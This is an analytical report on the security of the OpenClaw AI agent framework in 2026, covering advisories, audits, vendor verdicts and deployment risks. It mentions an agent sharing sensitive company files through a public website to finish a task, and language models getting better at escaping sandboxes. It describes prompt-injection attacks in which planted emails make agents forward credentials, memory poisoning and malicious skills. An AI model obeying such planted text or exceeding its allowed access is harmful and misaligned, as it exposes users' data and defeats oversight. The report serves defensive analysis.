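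The company AISLE found a more serious case in OpenClaw's extension for phone calls. The extension compared the end of the caller's number with the numbers on the permitted list. An anonymous call has no number, and an empty string matches the end of any number, so anonymous callers got through to the agent and its tools. AISLE scores this flaw 9.4. It also found that OpenClaw could accept a forged display name on the chat service Nextcloud Talk and did not enforce the list of permitted users on the streaming site Twitch.

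The fourth Claw Chain flaw, CVE-2026-44118, was a similar mistake on the local machine. A program started by the agent could falsely declare that it was acting for the owner, because OpenClaw checked that the program had a valid token but not whether the declaration was true. The program could then change the Gateway's configuration or schedule new jobs. The maintainers replaced the declaration with tokens issued by the server.

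OpenClaw gives the agent a tool for changing some of the Gateway's settings. The developers kept a list of settings the model was not allowed to change, but did not keep it up to date as they added new ones. Planted text could therefore lead the model to change how commands run or where credentials go, and the changes survived a restart. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as high, and the components it lists give a score of 8.8. Since version 2026.4.23, the model can change only a short list of permitted settings.

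Flaws of this kind were still appearing in the summer. The software project NixOS lists one with a score of 6.3. It let less trusted callers exceed their permissions in versions before 2026.6.5.

### What the reviews found

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the software they affected.

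| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels, such as Telegram | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| The step from model output to tool | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The Gateway had the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. The problem in the Telegram example recurred in the message channels. Each of 15 channels had its own code for recognising senders, and many relied on details that a sender could change. The 77 advisories about command rules largely come from a single assumption, that OpenClaw can tell what a command will do by reading its text. But the same command can be written in many ways, and each one that gets around the rules could produce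 another advisory.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace the overall pattern to trust checks that are scattered through the program, with each part applying its own rules. They also found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together gave an attacker a complete path from a model's tool call to running code on the host. Ranking the flaws by their individual scores would understate this combined risk.

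Two security firms had reached similar conclusions earlier. In mid-February, Fort reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that AISLE's automated system had found 15 of the 73 flaws published by then. One was critical, nine were high and five were moderate, and most involved a faulty check on who may use the agent. CertiK, using data up to 18 March, counted more than 280 advisories and more than 100 CVE numbers, including over 60 ways to bypass the lists of permitted senders. It considered careless configuration at least as risky as faulty code.

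These three reviews agree partly because they describe many of the same advisories. AISLE also had a commercial reason to rank itself first, since it sells the system that found the flaws. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) provides more independent evidence, drawn from what users and developers reported in public. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates from more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related.

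Akhond and colleagues assigned 521 weakness labels of 59 types to these reports. Access control failures were again among the most common, along with exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. One report can have several labels, so 521 labels don't mean 521 flaws. For example, a Reddit post about a single risky setup received five. The researchers also state that a label doesn't mean they confirmed the weakness was exploitable. Their study is therefore better evidence of the problems people encounter or worry about than of how many flaws OpenClaw has.

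### The Trail of Bits audit

A planned audit gives a more even picture of a program's security than reports from people who happen to look. Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under a programme that its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes as a partnership with OpenAI. Under the programme, AI models search open-source software for flaws, and the firm's engineers work with the maintainers on the results. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review the findings before maintainers receive them.

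The OpenClaw security audit confirmed 24 flaws, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release.

The causes were familiar. Permissions got lost when one agent request led to another, different parts of the program used different names for the same thing, and OpenClaw checked one resource but acted on another. A further problem mainly affects long-running agents. If a user withdraws a permission during a task, the agent must lose it immediately rather than at the start of the next task.

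The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging after the scores of 9.4 in February and 9.6 in May, but CVE-2026-44112 is a reason not to rely too much on severity labels. The auditor is an outside firm, but it worked under a programme of OpenAI, which has close ties to the project. The 24 flaws can't be compared directly with the 470 advisories, because one team found the 24 in a single engagement, while the 470 came from many people over two and a half months.

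### The maintainers' reply

In the blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, argues that many of the security reports the project received were worthless. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, it received 1,309 reports, published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical (87%). Steinberger gives examples such as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run programs on someone else's machine), although the agent is designed to run commands.

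OpenClaw judges security reports by a trust model in which each Gateway serves one operator or one team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so the project treats one teammate's ability to read another's conversations as expected behaviour. It also closes reports of prompt injection when the attack doesn't bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox.

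The complaint about noise is believable. Akhond and colleagues discarded about half of the issues labelled as security-related because they described no concrete concern. However, the maintainers are judging reports about their own software. The 87% may also overstate how bad the critical reports were, because a report that the maintainers accept but downgrade no longer counts as critical, while a rejected report may keep its original label.

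The trust model doesn't excuse the most serious flaws, and the project doesn't claim that it does. CVE-2026-25253 put even a single trusted operator at risk when they visited a web page. The operator had never agreed to trust the anonymous caller. The advisory on the Gateway's settings describes the AI model as "not a trusted principal", so letting it rewrite security settings fails the project's own standard. The maintainers fixed these flaws, and Steinberger acknowledges in his post that authentication errors and sandbox escapes are real bugs.

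Steinberger's claim that most of the hardening addresses "multi-user threats most users never hit" is less convincing. A quarter of the 470 advisories concern message channels. An agent with only one user still has to ignore strangers on Telegram, and a faulty list of permitted senders affects that user as much as it affects a company.

Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He writes that the researchers disabled guardrails and gave the agents broad command-line access without a sandbox, but presented the results as if users got this "out of the box". His objection about the guardrails is fair, but the one about the sandbox is not, because sandboxing is off by default.

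The last claim in the reply is that public scrutiny quickly made OpenClaw safer. The maintainers fixed the Claw Chain flaws within about a day, and the advisory counts fit the claim that reports have slowed. Dates from Suwansathit and colleagues give an average of 4.3 advisories a day in the first half of February, 12.5 in the second half, and 5.4 from March to mid-April. The project's total of 535 implies about 4.3 a day for the rest of April. A slower rate could mean that fewer flaws were left, that researchers had lost interest, or that the maintainers were publishing more slowly. None of this shows that a closed product would have done worse, because outsiders can't see how many flaws its developers find and fix.

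### What advisory counts can show

In a report published on 19 May, 360 Vulnerability Research Institute cited more than 535 advisories as evidence of "systemic fragility". The number shows that OpenClaw's developers released a powerful program before they had secured it, but not that OpenClaw is less secure than an agent with 20 advisories, because far fewer people may have looked for flaws in that agent. A published advisory normally means that a fix exists, so a user who updates promptly faces only the flaws that nobody has reported or fixed yet.

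Raw totals have smaller problems too. CVE-2026-25253 appeared in two advisories until GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) recorded the withdrawal of the duplicate.

The most important limitation of the advisory counts is that they largely omit prompt injection. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model reads, although controlled tests have repeatedly used such text to make OpenClaw agents act against their users. Under its rules, the project closes most reports of this kind because they don't involve a faulty check. A falling count therefore doesn't mean that the risk of prompt injection is falling.

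The counts are more useful for finding where the design is weak. If dozens of flaws come from having separate code for each message channel, replacing that code with one shared check is likely to prevent more flaws than fixing each channel in turn. Developers of other agents can use this to avoid the same mistakes.

### Risks in a fully updated agent

In August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Varonis tested an OpenClaw agent with access to a Gmail inbox containing invented customer data and credentials. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the test used four simulated phishing attacks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as the models. In one attack, an email asked for access to a test system, and the agent forwarded cloud keys, database passwords and SSH credentials to an outside address. Varonis has a commercial interest because it sells data protection, and four scenarios are too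 few to establish a success rate. The attack didn't rely on a software flaw, so updating the runtime's code might not have stopped it.

Updates also leave the project's design choices unchanged. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway, including other people's transcripts. If a team of five shares a Gateway and one person's agent follows a planted instruction, the attacker may be able to read all five people's conversations. OpenClaw's documentation explains how to narrow this access, but treats the default as intended behaviour.

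Some people also use OpenClaw without knowing which version they have, because other companies build it into their own products. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute examined OpenClaw and ten related products and found 23 flaws, only four of them in OpenClaw itself. The latest release of one business product contained an old copy of OpenClaw with a known flaw in its login checks. Once a user had logged in from a network address, the software accepted further requests from that address without checking who sent them. Customers who installed every update would still have the flaw until the vendor replaced its copy of OpenClaw.

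## What do Microsoft and the security firms conclude?

None of the companies that assessed OpenClaw in the first months of 2026 considered it fit to run on a work computer as shipped. Some blame OpenClaw's design, while others blame AI agents in general. Their advice ranges from deleting the program to running it under supervision.

### Microsoft's February verdict

On 19 February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers advised companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". Companies normally keep untrusted code away from lasting credentials. For example, a security team studying a suspicious attachment would run it on a machine with no valuable accounts, and a backup program would get lasting credentials only after someone had decided to trust its code. OpenClaw, however, can download skills and act on strangers' text while it holds the user's tokens,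 so the researchers call it unsuitable for a "standard personal or enterprise workstation".

They write that for most environments the right decision about OpenClaw "may be not to deploy it". For organisations that still want to test it, they recommend a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a separate physical computer, with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data.

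In the post, Microsoft bases its argument on OpenClaw's design and supports it with a five-step attack scenario and public reports of malicious skills. The post includes no tests of OpenClaw and no count of affected customers. OpenClaw's own documentation confirms the main premises, that sandboxing is off by default and that an agent with command access can read stored credentials.

A table in the post matches six areas of security work with Microsoft products, such as Entra for identities and Purview for data protection. However, the five measures that the researchers treat as a minimum, including isolation and regular rebuilding, require none of these products.

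### Four security firms

On 29 January, Palo Alto Networks concluded that OpenClaw "is not designed to be used in an enterprise ecosystem", and labelled this the authors' opinion. OpenClaw's developers would largely agree, since they describe it as a personal assistant for one trusted operator.

The supporting argument is weaker. The post claims that OpenClaw is open to a "full spectrum failure" on a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses. But the post's entry for uncontrolled communication between agents concerns possible future versions, so it doesn't show a present failure on all ten, and it reports no tests. The post recommends an OWASP guide rather than a Palo Alto Networks product, which makes it the least commercial of the four firms' posts.

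CrowdStrike's conclusions of 4 February are often more cautious than its language. It warned that OpenClaw could become a "powerful AI backdoor agent" if employees install it on company machines or connect it to company systems and leave it misconfigured. Besides its staged attack on a Discord server, CrowdStrike reported a growing number of OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet, many without encryption, but gave no figure.

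Much of the post explains how CrowdStrike's Falcon products find and remove OpenClaw. The removal package stops the program, uninstalls it, and deletes its scheduled jobs and the configuration folders in every user's home directory. The steps CrowdStrike lists don't include revoking the agent's tokens, so stolen tokens could still work after the cleanup.

Chang and colleagues at Cisco, who published their post on 28 January, were the bluntest. They called OpenClaw "groundbreaking" for its capabilities and "an absolute nightmare" for security. They concluded that it "fails decisively" after running one malicious skill. They didn't run the skill on any other agent, so the result can't show that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors. Their broader worries are easier to defend. For example, companies' leak-detection tools may miss data that an agent sends out as part of its normal work, and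 employees may bring such agents into the workplace without realising the risk.

A Cisco blog post of 13 March was much more positive. According to Cisco, its head of operations had invited about 40 early users within the company to discuss their experiences. The employee who wrote the post had installed OpenClaw on a personal Mac, under a separate account without administrator rights and with the sandbox on. Connecting it to iMessage required access to the whole disk. The employee compared this to handing over "a master key" and decided against it. With less access, the agent still turned a five-hour recording into a searchable transcript and a summary. The employee judged OpenClaw "not enterprise-ready out of the box" but "directionally correct". This is one person's experience, but it shows that a careful user can benefit from the program without granting all the access it requests.

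Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, from February, compares OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, using a framework the firm introduced in 2024 to rate the capabilities of digital assistants. The two scored about the same in most categories, though OpenClaw scored lower on conversation and media. OpenClaw scored higher on autonomy because it had no compulsory approval step, whereas ChatGPT Agent asked the user to approve sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and refused bank transfers altogether.

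From this comparison, Trend Micro concluded that OpenClaw amplifies existing risks but creates no new categories of risk, and that it is unsuitable for casual use. The comparison rates features and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The firm also found people on a criminal forum discussing OpenClaw skills for running botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Trend Micro ends by presenting several parts of its Vision One platform, but concedes that no single tool can eliminate the risks.

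### Gartner and Singapore

Gartner sells advice to companies rather than security software. Its first strong warning concerned browsers with built-in agents. In December 2025, it recommended that companies block these browsers until they could manage the risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. The reasons included prompt injection, stolen credentials, and ordinary mistakes, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. Gartner also worried that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training.

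Gartner issued an advisory on OpenClaw in early 2026. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) quotes Gartner as calling the security risks "unacceptable" and the design "insecure by default". Gartner was especially concerned about unapproved installations, because one compromised computer could expose all the API keys and OAuth tokens on it. The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* reports that Gartner urged administrators to get rid of OpenClaw, just as several cloud companies began selling it as a service. Gartner reserves its full reports for clients, so outsiders can see its conclusions more easily than its evidence.

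Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, does not sell security products. IMDA's *Case Study*, dated 14 May 2026, advises against using the open-source version of OpenClaw in "mission-critical environments". For companies, these include production systems and anything that handles sensitive data, and for individuals, financial transactions. IMDA also advises against installing this version on a main work or personal device that contains sensitive data.

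Unlike Gartner's reported advice, the case study is meant to help people experiment. IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, and asks users to accept the resulting risk deliberately rather than through default settings they never looked at. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency endorsed the study two weeks later. The agency's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) describes both "real productivity benefits" and serious risks.

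IMDA's case study agrees with the vendors, but it is not fully independent of them. Microsoft, the Chinese technology company Tencent and several other companies contributed to it. Its advice to create "accounts, tokens and datasets that exist solely for the agent's purpose" repeats Microsoft's February wording almost exactly. Its description of a memory attack assembled from harmless-looking fragments closely follows Palo Alto Networks' January post, with an invented example about financial reports. Its figures on malicious skills come from Koi, now a subsidiary of Palo Alto Networks. The study shows that a public body found the vendors' reasoning persuasive, but it contains little new evidence that the reasoning is right.

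| Assessor, 2026 | Verdict on OpenClaw | Evidence of its own | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues at Cisco, January | "An absolute nightmare" | A scan of one skill | Security products; the scanner is free |
| Palo Alto Networks, January | Not designed for companies | None; it argues from the design | Security products |
| CrowdStrike, February | A possible backdoor if badly configured | One staged attack; sightings of exposed instances | Detection, removal and prompt filtering |
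| Microsoft, February | Untrusted code with lasting credentials | None; design and a scenario | Security products, Windows and an agent |
| Trend Micro, February | Unsuitable for casual use | A comparison of features; criminal forum posts | Security products |
| Gartner, quoted by Security Boulevard, February | "Unacceptable" risk | Mostly reserved for clients | Research and advice |
| IMDA, May | Not for mission-critical use | Contributors' experience | Nothing |

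### Is OpenClaw the problem, or are agents?

Trend Micro argues that the main risks apply to agents "regardless of how the assistant is implemented". Even a perfectly configured OpenClaw with every known flaw fixed would have to read untrusted text and act on it. The attacks on Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browsers support Trend Micro's argument, because neither involved OpenClaw.

But the implementation matters a great deal. With the same model, Li and colleagues poisoned an agent's files about ten times as often on OpenClaw as on SeClaw. This result is hard to reconcile with Trend Micro's "regardless", even though the test was somewhat unfair to OpenClaw. Trend Micro's own comparison also suggests that implementation matters, because an agent that has to ask before sending an email gives its user a chance to stop it from following a planted instruction.

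Several of OpenClaw's worst problems were also unrelated to language models. It accepted phone calls from anonymous strangers and gave its login token to any website that requested it. The maintainers fixed these mistakes, and other agents need not make them.

The assessors may seem to disagree because some are describing a risk common to all agents and others are describing a particular product. Every agent that reads untrusted text is exposed to prompt injection, and no product has been shown to eliminate the risk. How often attacks succeed and what they can reach depend on the product and its settings. Gartner's description of OpenClaw as "insecure by default" is therefore a fair criticism of that product, but switching to another agent wouldn't eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

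The United Nations University (UNU) considers OpenClaw's single-user design correct for an assistant on one's own machine but a security failure for an organisation, since a shared deployment can mix one person's conversations and keys with another's. Microsoft's researchers would disagree about personal use, because they also advise against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal computer. Even someone who shares the assistant with no one can still receive malicious mail from strangers.

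### A new risk, or old access?

Sources disagree about whether the threats are new. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), published in July, calls the threats to AI systems "fundamentally different from anything security teams have defended before". But a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who does not sell security products, told Fortune (2026) that the concerns about OpenClaw were "pretty classic".

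Others blame the access that people give to agents. Cosgrove (2026) argues this in a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) similarly locates the danger in agents that start as personal experiments and gain highly privileged access to company systems before anyone notices. *CISO Edge*, a Gartner report by Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne (2025), advised security chiefs that most AI risks "do not need a new set of controls". That advice allows for exceptions, and it was written in August 2025, three months before OpenClaw's first commit.

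Suppose the mail sorter's token covers calendars, documents and contacts as well as mail, and a planted instruction makes the agent copy the documents. This damage comes from excessive access, and the old remedy of granting less would have prevented it. Now suppose the user has limited the token to Gmail and wants the agent to answer routine messages. The agent needs to read and send mail, so none of its access is excessive, but an instruction planted in a newsletter can still make it forward a password-reset message.

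Excessive access therefore explains how much an attacker can reach, but not why a sentence in a newsletter can start the attack. This way of starting an attack resembles SQL injection, but nobody has found an equally dependable fix for it.

Published records give more support to the "inherited" side, because few of OpenClaw's advisories concern text the model reads and few malicious skills attack the agent's own instructions. But the advisories largely leave out prompt injection, and the skills may reflect criminals' habits more than what is possible, since fake installers that worked on people before agents existed still work on them now.

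CrowdStrike's evidence for a fundamental change is thin. It reports that its threat hunters see 2.5 times as many detection leads from agents as from humans on the computers they monitor. A lead is something for an analyst to investigate, and may turn out to be harmless. Agents can also run far more commands in a day than a person can, and CrowdStrike doesn't adjust for this, so the ratio doesn't show that an agent's actions are riskier. CrowdStrike also describes an agent that tried to share sensitive company files through a public website to finish a task, which is a worrying mistake but one an employee could also make.

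Whether the risk is new affects what companies buy. If it is fundamentally new, they need a new kind of product, and CrowdStrike argues for one in its July post, a category called AI detection and response. If the risk is mostly old, they can extend the identity and access tools they already have, which benefits the companies that sell those tools. The mail sorter needs some of both, because a narrower token limits the damage from an attack but can't prevent it.

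### Ban, remove, isolate or govern?

Many organisations began by banning OpenClaw. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* lists the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot Market among those that kept OpenClaw off their networks, and reports that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon later restricted it too. China barred it from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies, but subsidised its use in the private sector.

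In September, the project itself admitted that most IT departments ban such agents by default, which fits this pattern. Lin made the admission while announcing OpenClaw Enterprise, which is intended to solve the problem, but the project has little reason to exaggerate resistance to its main product. Lin added that deployment of persistent agents remained limited almost a year after OpenClaw's launch. The announcement attributes this to the lack of a common standard for security and governance, which is close to what outside assessors had criticized since January.

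Opponents of bans mostly argue that bans don't last. Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable", and recommended assessing the particular services behind each AI browser. Assured (2026) suggests that companies find out who is using OpenClaw, then approve it, add guardrails, or deny it and offer an approved alternative. Otherwise, a determined employee may run an agent on a personal laptop, where the employer can't see it.

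Adversa AI, which argues for a "security strategy, not a ban", sells security for AI systems, and a company that kept agents out would need less of that security. But security firms can also profit from bans, as CrowdStrike's removal package shows, so both positions can serve a commercial interest.

Sophos, another security firm, regards OpenClaw as an interesting research project that people can run "safely" (Sophos's quotation marks) only in a disposable sandbox without access to sensitive data. This is close to Microsoft's position. Strict isolation is suitable for evaluating an agent, but it removes much of the reason for having one, since an agent without access to the user's real inbox can't sort it.

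The four responses make more sense as policies for different installations than as competing policies for all of them. A company can remove unapproved copies of OpenClaw from work laptops, isolate a pilot on a separate machine, and govern a managed agent that needs real company data. IMDA comes closest to this approach. It distinguishes personal or developer experiments from internal company use and from agents that deal with the public, and asks for stronger safeguards where the risks are higher. A ban is still reasonable for a company that can't tell these cases apart, because it can't know which copies to remove.

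### What changed after the first warnings

Gartner's advice appears to have softened first. Its Chinese-language webinar *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), recorded on 11 May, promised to explain how to use OpenClaw safely and acknowledged that employees were pressing their companies to allow it. *Gartner SRM 2026 Signals a Cybersecurity Shift From Prevention to Resilience* (Freestone, 2026) reported that resilience, identity and the governance of agents were central themes at Gartner's security conference in June. Different analysts at Gartner may hold different views, so this is a change of emphasis rather than a formal retraction.

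Microsoft's change was more striking. On 2 June, less than four months after advising against OpenClaw on ordinary computers, it had Steinberger demonstrate OpenClaw running on Windows at its Build conference. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) states that OpenClaw "now runs the node and gateway securely on Windows" using Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system that limits the files and websites an agent can reach.

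The two positions are compatible in principle, because Microsoft's February objection was to running OpenClaw without isolation. But its researchers had asked for "a fully isolated environment", such as a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, and the first preview of MXC offered two weaker forms of separation. One confines a process inside the user's own environment, and the other gives the agent a separate Windows session and account. Small virtual machines were still on the roadmap, and Microsoft said it wanted them partly because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. The word "securely" therefore overstated the protection in this early preview, which fell short of the standard Microsoft's own researchers had set.

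*Microsoft Build 2026*, by the research firm Forrester, says detailed access controls in the operating system should help, but that it is "unclear how well users will implement these controls". The February verdict also depended on users, since someone who follows all of its advice is much safer than someone who clicks through the setup.

In July, CrowdStrike also shifted its emphasis from removing agents to controlling them. It planned a live inventory of the agents on a company's computers, a risk score for each agent, and a way to block a malicious skill everywhere without removing the agents. Its examples now included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as well as OpenClaw. The new functions were not yet in public testing. CrowdStrike had offered prompt filtering for OpenClaw since February, so the July plan expanded its earlier position more than it reversed it.

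By autumn, Microsoft was selling the same kind of control. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes features that assess each agent's risk and can block its changes, call in a human or shut it down. At Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, Holeček presented further tools for securing agents (*Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception*, 2026). *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Windows administrators can now search for 60 types of local agent, including Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot, and restrict the unapproved ones.

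No firm appears to have explicitly withdrawn its original verdict on OpenClaw, but the firms changed their recommendation from blocking it to supervising many agents. In the meantime, the software had improved, and customers had started using agents whether or not their security departments approved. Vendors can also charge for supervision every year.

### What the assessors stand to gain

A security firm can mislead without publishing anything false. It can pick the most alarming skill in a registry, as Cisco did, or an attack that its own filter is known to stop. It can also recommend a product when a free settings change would be enough. These choices mislead readers more about how common a danger is and what the remedy costs than about whether the danger exists.

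Outsiders have confirmed much of what the firms found:

- University researchers have repeatedly made OpenClaw agents follow planted instructions, in far larger tests than CrowdStrike's.
- Several groups have found malicious skills on ClawHub independently of Cisco, including Snyk.
- Deng and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, showed that planted text can affect later sessions, which Palo Alto Networks had argued without a test.
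- Krebs on Security (2026), an independent news site, reported on exposed control pages using the work of Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester.

Some of these outsiders have products of their own. Snyk sells security tools and O'Reilly founded a security firm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of the universities. It still carries some weight, because they compete with the first group and would gain from proving it wrong. The claims that nobody outside has confirmed are mostly about remedies and trends, including the effectiveness of CrowdStrike's filter against OpenClaw attacks in general and its ratio of 2.5. Buyers have most reason to be sceptical of these claims, because they lead directly to a sale.

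The market is also crowded. *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026* (Alspach, 2026) lists CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Google and Cyera among the companies expanding in browser and agent security. Each competitor has a reason to expose its rivals' weak claims, but little reason to say that the overall problem is smaller than customers fear.

Companies that also sell agents have the opposite incentive, because they gain when customers believe that agents, or at least the ones they sell, are safe enough to use. NVIDIA sells the chips that many AI models run on, provides the OpenShell sandbox, scans ClawHub's skills and helped to develop OpenClaw Enterprise. IMDA mentions NVIDIA's NemoClaw as a more secure version of OpenClaw, but cites no comparative test. Two of the flaws that Cyera reported in April let attackers get past the file limits in OpenClaw's OpenShell sandbox,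 so components still need testing even when they come from NVIDIA.

Microsoft's February warning about OpenClaw could be entirely correct and still help to sell Scout, Microsoft's own agent based on OpenClaw's technology. Microsoft introduced Scout in June, on the same day that it showed OpenClaw on Windows (Microsoft, 2026). The warning concerned a free program that customers run themselves, while Scout is a managed alternative for organisations that already use Microsoft's services. The warning therefore did not clearly go against Microsoft's interest, and Microsoft's involvement with agents is not a reason to find it more credible.

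404 Media reported that an internal planning document for Scout listed making users addicted as an explicit goal. If Microsoft judges Scout's success by that goal, it has a reason to give the agent more work and more access, while its security researchers recommend less.

Scout follows several of those researchers' recommendations. Each agent has its own identity, so logs can record its actions separately from its user's. Microsoft says the system treats the agent's container as untrusted and keeps the tokens outside it. Omar Shahine, the executive behind the project, had also given his private OpenClaw assistant its own email address and Apple ID, and divided its work among several agents with different access.

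In February, the researchers advised giving OpenClaw access only to non-sensitive information, but Scout connects to its user's email, chats, calendar and files, because it would be of little use otherwise. Microsoft relies instead on approved destinations, human sign-off for some actions and rules that block leaks. It assures customers that they will know "nothing sensitive leaked along the way", but the launch posts contain no attack tests to support this. Testing Scout against the 169 attacks that Zhao and colleagues tried on OpenClaw would be a good start.

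## How does the exposure differ between personal and corporate devices?

Microsoft's advice against running OpenClaw on an ordinary workstation applies equally to home and office computers. Microsoft's researchers reason that the runtime inherits the trust of the machine it runs on and of the identities it can use. The machine and the identities may belong to different parties, since an employee can use an agent to sort private mail on a work laptop or work mail on a home computer. There are therefore four combinations of personal or corporate device with personal or corporate account.

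| Device and accounts | What the agent can reach | Who can see it | Who can cut it off | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal device, personal accounts | Private files and accounts | The user | The user | The user |
| Corporate device, corporate accounts | Company files and accounts, often the internal network | The employer | The employer | The employer and its customers |
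| Corporate device, personal accounts | Company files, private accounts | The employer sees the program, the employee sees the accounts | The employer can remove the program, the employee can revoke the tokens | Both |
| Personal device, corporate accounts | Private files, company accounts | The employee; the employer may see only valid logins | The employer can revoke the tokens, the employee can remove the program | Mostly the employer |

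### When one party controls everything

On a home computer, the mail-sorting agent can by default open any file its user can. If a family shares one login, that includes the whole family's files. The user is the only person likely to notice an odd message in the sent folder, and has to revoke the agent's access at each service. IMDA mentions that individuals could suffer financial loss and embarrassment. Friends and relatives can be harmed too, because the inbox contains their messages, and probably nobody asked their permission to let an agent read it.

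An agent on a company laptop with company accounts can do more damage than one on a personal device. It may reach shared drives, source code and internal sites that aren't on the public internet, and the loss can extend to customers. But the employer controls both the laptop and the accounts, so it can disconnect the laptop and revoke the tokens without the employee's help. An investigator can also compare the mail log with what the agent was running on the laptop at the time.

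### A private inbox on a work laptop

Suppose an employee installs the mail sorter on a work laptop but connects only a private Gmail account. The agent has no company login, but it can open the company files on the laptop, and it reads mail that doesn't pass through the company's filters. An instruction in a newsletter sent to the private account could lead the agent to email a customer list from Gmail.

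The employer can find and delete the agent, but only the employee can revoke its Gmail token, so the employer has to notify the employee. The employer's investigators may also find private correspondence in the agent's transcripts, which creates a separate privacy problem.

### Company tokens on a home computer

The hardest case for an employer is an agent that runs on an employee's own machine with access to work accounts. Sonnen (2026), in *OpenClaw*, describes an employee who buys a Mac mini, installs OpenClaw at home with a single command, and connects it to work Outlook, Slack and GitHub accounts. The employer's device management, malware protection and leak detection don't cover the machine. The employee finds the agent useful and isn't trying to get around the rules.

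Sonnen doesn't name an employer, so this is better read as an illustration than as a documented case. The article also says that telemetry from the security firm Bitdefender confirmed the pattern, but it doesn't say how many employees or companies were involved. Sonnen works for Sentinel Technologies, which offers to help customers find such agents.

If the mail sorter runs on that Mac mini, the company's mail service receives a valid token from the employee's home IP address at seven each morning. If the employee often works from home, that address is already familiar. Sonnen recommends looking for unfamiliar devices and for requests from residential IP addresses at three in the morning. This could reveal an agent that runs overnight, but requests from an agent that runs during office hours look much like the employee's own. An agent on a rented server might be easier to spot, because employees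 rarely read their mail from a data centre.

What the employer sees also depends on how the employee connected the agent. An OAuth approval normally appears in the company's list of connected apps, but the app's name may not identify the agent, because a gog user can register a personal Google app and call it anything. An agent that uses a logged-in browser needs no separate approval, so the employer sees only a login.

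The employer can stop most further access by revoking the tokens and ending the sessions, which it can do without touching the Mac mini. Without the employee's cooperation, it can't delete the mail already in the agent's transcripts, check whether somebody has copied the transcripts, or find out why the agent sent a particular message. The employee can also reconnect the agent unless the employer blocks new approvals.

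The employee decides to install the agent and gets its help, but the employer and its customers bear most of the loss if something goes wrong. So a company can't count on the employee's caution to protect it, even if the employee is fairly careful with private accounts.

A single agent can also hold both personal and corporate information. In February 2026, Cato Networks (2026) found a criminal offering access to a British chief executive's computer, including an OpenClaw assistant. According to the listing, the assistant held company databases, private conversations, and keys to a personal trading account. Revoking the company's tokens would have protected only some of this information.

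### How companies look for agents

Most discovery methods start from the device. CrowdStrike checks for running processes, installed packages, background services and OpenClaw's configuration folders. The package check can find a copy that isn't running. Microsoft's published searches look for the program's three names in records of the last 30 days, so they can miss an agent that last ran more than 30 days ago. Another search lists the skills that users have installed from ClawHub, starting with those on the fewest devices, because rare skills deserve closer review. VentureBeat suggests that companies without specialised tools search their computers for the .openclaw folder.

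All of these methods need management or monitoring software on the device, so they find nothing on an employee's own Mac mini. Searching by name can also fail on managed devices, since some companies build OpenClaw into products with other names.

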